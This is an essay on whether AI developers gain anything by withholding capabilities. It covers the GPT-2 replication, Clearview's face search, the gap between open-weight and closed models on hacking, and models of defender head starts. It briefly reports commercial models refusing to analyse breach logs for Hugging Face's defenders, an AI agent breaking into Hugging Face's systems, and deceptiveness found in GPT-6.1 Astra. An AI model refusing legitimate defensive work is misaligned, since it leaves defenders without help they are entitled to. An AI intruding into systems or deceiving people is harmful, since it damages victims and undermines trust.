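A company has less reason than a country to hold back. In the example with a cost of 25, a country loses by accelerating alone because it bears the full cost. A firm that received the same rewards but bore only a tenth of the cost would get 73.5 by accelerating and 60 by keeping to the normal pace. Developers do not have to pay for slightly raising the risk of nuclear war, and customers do not pay extra for a lower risk. Criminal misuse, however, can lead to lawsuits.

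The firm would also find it hard to tell whether its caution was helping. Governments keep the vulnerabilities of their submarines and command networks secret, and Winter-Levy observes that AI experts mostly know little about nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts are often behind on AI. Foreign governments may not give the firm credit for its caution. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

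Competition is the other obstacle to holding back. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic says it cannot commit by itself to the precautions it recommends for the whole industry, but it has committed to some precautions when it can be confident that competitors are taking them too. This argument applies the reasoning of the RAND model to companies, and it also serves the interests of a firm that wants to continue development.

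On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Anthropic may lose customers because of the pause. But pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or supplying them to a government, so a foreign government worried about its submarines would have little reason to feel safer.

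## How cheaper development shortens the delay that withholding buys

Withholding a capability delays other people only until they find a substitute, such as a rival's model, a reproduction or a stolen copy. As development gets cheaper, more people can build their own. In 2019 two students reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2 before OpenAI had released it in full, and a small start-up built the kind of face-search tool that Google had refused to release. Open-weight models now trail the best public ones by roughly three to seven months. The shorter delay makes one company's restraint less useful, but it also makes the first few weeks with a new model more valuable to defenders.

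### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

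OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By August, when it published a version with 774 million parameters, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had published the full-sized model. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had deliberately adopted similar staged releases.

Two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modelling, then published their own copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted the code of a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had done. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, which it wasn't, and that a public copy would help people detect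 machine-written text. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another programmer, ConnorJL, described training a copy in about a week.

OpenAI released the full model that November, almost nine months after announcing it. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse and conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without a release. It also said it was finishing the staged release as planned, to provide a test case for later models.

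Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, for 32 chips running for a week at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, using eight chips for three hours. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year. Most of the saving came from better chips and methods, which cut the chip-hours needed from 5,376 to 24. The price of a chip-hour fell only from $8 to about $3.

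Money was not the main obstacle in 2019, though, since the students' copy cost about as much as the original. Most of the groups that could have published a copy chose not to, and the delay lasted until one group disagreed. Cheaper development increases the number of groups that might disagree. Suppose each group able to reproduce a model has a 5% chance of publishing it in a given year, independently of the others. With five such groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 23%. With 50 equally cautious groups, it is 92%.

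### Face search

In May 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that the company had built a face-recognition system and "withheld it", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He gave privacy as the reason and said that, as far as he knew, Google had never stopped any other technology after building it. He did not expect every company to hold back, and predicted that "some company, by the way, is going to cross that line", according to Computerworld's *Google won't dabble in facial recognition search system*.

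Other companies also held back. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, told the digital rights group EFF that Facebook had developed similar technology and decided it was too much to release. In *'I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before'*, Hill recalls a workshop in Washington where the only thing companies, officials and privacy campaigners agreed on was that nobody should release an app for identifying strangers.

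Clearview AI, a small start-up, launched one in 2017. Its software copied photographs from public websites without anyone's consent. For example, the payment service Venmo showed real transactions on its homepage with the users' pictures, and Clearview's software collected those pictures every few seconds until it had millions. When Hill revealed the company's existence in January 2020, it had 3 billion faces, which later grew to 30 billion. More than 200 law enforcement agencies were using the tool before the public knew about it.

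Hill expected to find a technical mastermind behind Clearview but never did. In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023), she explains that the technology had become accessible enough for "marginal characters" to build a very powerful tool. She calls this an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one.

That is mostly right, but Google's system differed from Clearview's. The Star Tribune reported that Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that Google's system had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of them were online. Clearview claimed 98.6% accuracy. In the meantime, recognition software had improved and people had posted many more photographs, which a start-up could collect for free. The six years between Schmidt's statement and Clearview's app were therefore due partly to restraint and partly to the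 time the technology needed to become good and cheap.

Google and other companies had little power over Clearview once it existed. Google sent a letter demanding that Clearview delete the photographs, but as far as Hill knows, it did not change its practices and the companies did not sue. Clearview limits its tool to the police, but imitators soon sold face search to anyone. Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) describes one of them, PimEyes, which cost about $30 a month.

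Meta also dropped the idea of adding face recognition to its smart glasses, but The Information later reported that the company was working on it again. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in Meta's app. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reports that the main components had been there since January, though the feature did not appear to be switched on. Meta said it was only exploring the technology. It removed the code a day after WIRED found it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

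Bad publicity could still influence Meta, which has a reputation and a large business to protect, but Clearview had neither when it started. Cheaper development therefore adds competitors, including some with much less to lose by releasing a capability.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model gives anyone who can run it a substitute for a closed one. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only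 as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

Two later estimates differ. The research group Epoch AI found a gap close to AISI's upper figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

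| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking ability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

These estimates measure different things. Raschka used general benchmark scores, and a model can match another's average score without matching its hacking ability. Long attacks also require a model to follow a plan over many steps, and open-weight models may be slower to learn this than individual skills. AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer of those tests, and it cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan.

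The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were older than Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would catch up with those two as quickly. This may be part of why Epoch AI's figure is higher, but the two groups may also have measured the gap differently, so we can't conclude from their figures that the gap has grown.

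These comparisons all leave out the time a developer has a model before anyone else can use it. If a company withholds a finished model for nine weeks and an equivalent open-weight model appears three months after the release, the company has had that capability for about five months before the open-weight version exists. Withholding may also delay the open-weight model, because competitors cannot distill a model until they have access to it.

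Not everyone can use a published model as a substitute, either. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the developer of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A national laboratory can arrange that more easily than a small hospital can. But people who can rent access may pay very little. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse on the long attack, though, so it is a good substitute only for some purposes.

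### Who waits longest for a substitute

Withholding a model may delay defenders more than attackers if attackers can steal or copy it and the people defending hospitals and open-source software cannot. Commey's paper represents this possibility mathematically, with each group finding an adequate substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. The chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

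A group may have several routes to a substitute, and the rates for each route add up. If attackers would get one by theft at a rate of 0.25 per year, by distillation at 0.25 and from a rival's release at 0.5, their overall rate is 1 per year, so they wait a year on average.

Commey's main example gives well-equipped attackers a rate of 0.95 and defenders a rate of 0.70. After a year of restriction, there is a 39% chance that the attackers still have no substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders have none. Immediate release would therefore have added more to the defenders' access at that point. When Commey measures access over the whole future, giving less weight to later years, attackers under restriction keep 73% of the access an immediate release would have given them, and defenders keep 67%. In Commey's model, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if their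 rate is higher than the defenders'.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. As Commey recounts, the company's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the models' safeguards treated as dangerous. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The attacking agent was running with reduced safeguards inside an OpenAI test, so the defenders had faced tighter restrictions than the attacker. This single incident does not show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

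Commey stresses that the model does not show that developers should release everything, because some attackers have no good substitute. A teenager who wants to break into a school's network cannot steal or train a frontier model, so λ for such people may be close to zero, and a public release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

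The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 per year and defenders at a rate of 0.5, and the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. A release after one year adds 5 × e^(−2), or 0.68 units of capability, to the attackers and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, to the defenders. The attackers gain more even though they were much quicker to find substitutes.

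Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before such a release did best in 31%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. Continued developer control did best in 32% of cases when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, and in 8% when the ranges were narrowed. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so these percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than any real model.

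The model also shows how a company's interests can differ from the public's. Restricting access to an AI system protects the developer's subscription income whether or not it helps defenders, so the developer may restrict access for too long. The developer may also release a system too early if openness damages a competitor and other people suffer the misuse.

### The chance that defenders finish first

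Giving defenders a model early helps them only if they finish their repairs before attackers have the same ability. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, which is two in three if their rate is twice the attackers'. The bracketed term is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends and everyone gets the model.

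For example, if defenders take three months on average to write, test and install a repair, μ is 4. A nine-week head start is 9/52 of a year. If attackers need six months on average to find a substitute, λ is 2 and defenders have about a 43% chance of finishing first. If attackers need three months, λ is 4 and the chance falls to about 37%. The table also covers other head starts, including the 13 days that Google gave cyber defenders with Gemini 4 Argon.

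| Head start | Attackers need six months on average | Three months | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Nine weeks | 43% | 37% | 23% |
| Six months | 63% | 49% | 25% |
| No time limit | 67% | 50% | 25% |

These inputs are illustrative. The first two waiting times for attackers are similar to recent estimates of the open-weight gap, but a particular attacker may need more or less time than the gap between release dates. The three-month repair time is also a guess. Fixing a serious open-source flaw found by Mythos Preview and getting users to install the fix would typically take about two months, but most of the flaws reported by May still had no fix.

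The attackers' speed makes little difference when the head start is short, but much more when it is long. Even if no attacker could find a substitute, defenders who need three months on average would have only a 50% chance of finishing in nine weeks. If attackers need only a month, extending the head start from nine weeks to six months raises the defenders' chance only from 23% to 25%.

Faster repairs help defenders much more than a longer head start does. Suppose attackers need three months and the head start is nine weeks. If defenders cut their average repair time from three months to one, their chance of finishing first rises from 37% to 70%. At the old speed, even an unlimited head start would raise it to only 50%. A developer that expects competitors to catch up quickly should therefore spend more on helping people check and install repairs, rather than rely only on a longer delay.

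The formula describes a typical defender, so many systems would remain exposed even if the chance were 70%. It also treats attackers as equally likely to find a substitute in any week, but a new open-weight model could give one to thousands of attackers on the same day. Finally, it doesn't account for a developer giving defenders extra time by withholding the most dangerous ability for longer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

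### How falling costs change the incentive to hold back

Cheaper development weakens a company's reasons to withhold a capability. If competitors will soon offer the same capability, withholding it prevents less harm and protects less revenue. As in the earlier example, an established firm that has shelved a product may rush it out once an outsider can afford to build it. Similarly, a cautious developer may still think a capability is dangerous but no longer believe that withholding it will keep it from anyone.

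*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models how competition can lead companies to release too early. Each firm's product improves with time, but the first to release takes most of the market. Suppose that quality after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*) of the maximum, that firms value income 10% less for each year they wait, and that the first to release gets 60% of the market. A firm with no competitor would wait 2.4 years and release a product at 91% of maximum quality. With a competitor, both firms would release after less than nine months, at 51%.

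In Qi's model, adding more firms makes the rush worse. But the model assumes that a better product is also a safer one. That assumption fits faults that more work might correct, such as the deceptiveness OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it fits hacking ability poorly, because a more capable model can do more damage. So Qi's result is stronger evidence that competition cuts testing short than that it leads firms to release dangerous abilities.

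Falling costs also help defenders. Once a capability becomes cheap, small organisations can use it to check their own software. At AISI's prices, the saving is very large for tasks that an older open-weight model can do. The danger is greatest before these organisations have checked their software, so even a short delay can be valuable if the developer uses it to give access to the people who maintain widely used software.

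### States, chips and agreements

When many people can build something, preventing its use depends less on any one developer's restraint and more on rules that apply to all of them. For example, Google refused to release face search, but Madison Square Garden's owners still used face recognition in New York to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing them. Hill told The Markup that they did not use it at their theatre in Chicago because a 2008 Illinois law bars companies from collecting people's faceprints without their consent.

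However, laws are hard to enforce across borders. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia decided that Clearview had broken their privacy laws, but Hill found that similar companies continued to offer face search online. PimEyes had its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates and legal offices in the Caribbean, and the man who ran it lived in Georgia. Governments that want to limit a cheap capability need enforceable agreements with other governments.

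Governments can also control the chips that developers need. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, although in January 2026 it began reviewing export applications for some of these chips case by case instead of refusing by default. Commey notes that such controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China also cannot use its rules for public AI services to recall copies that people have downloaded abroad.

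Better training methods also weaken chip controls. Karpathy needed less than half a percent of the chip-hours that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. Some of that reduction came from newer chips, which export controls can block, but software improvements can spread anywhere. Chip controls are therefore most useful for capabilities near the frontier, where training still takes very many chips.

### Why leaders can keep their lead

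One objection is that a few companies can stay ahead indefinitely, because the best models are getting more expensive to build even as old ones get cheaper to match. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, almost 1,900 times as many. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on new models, more than any pair of students could afford.

There is good reason to think that withholding can still work for a while, since a developer at the frontier decides when other people first get a new capability. In 2026 only a few developers could have built a model like Mythos Preview, and their lead may grow if they use unreleased models to speed up their own research. AISI's warning about the recent jumps in hacking ability also supports this view.

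But staying ahead does not keep any particular capability scarce. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls 2.5-fold each year, as GPT-2's did. Matching it would cost $160 million after two years and about $10 million after five. By then the original developer might have a far better model, but many more companies and governments could afford the old one. GPT-2 is small and well studied, so its rate may not apply to a frontier model, and distillation or theft could provide a substitute much sooner.

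A shorter lead also makes the same delay more expensive for the developer. If competitors are 18 months behind, withholding a model for nine weeks uses up about 12% of the time the developer could sell it without an equal competitor. If they are three months behind, it uses up 69%. The same nine weeks would then be much stronger evidence that the developer was willing to give something up, but would protect the public no better.
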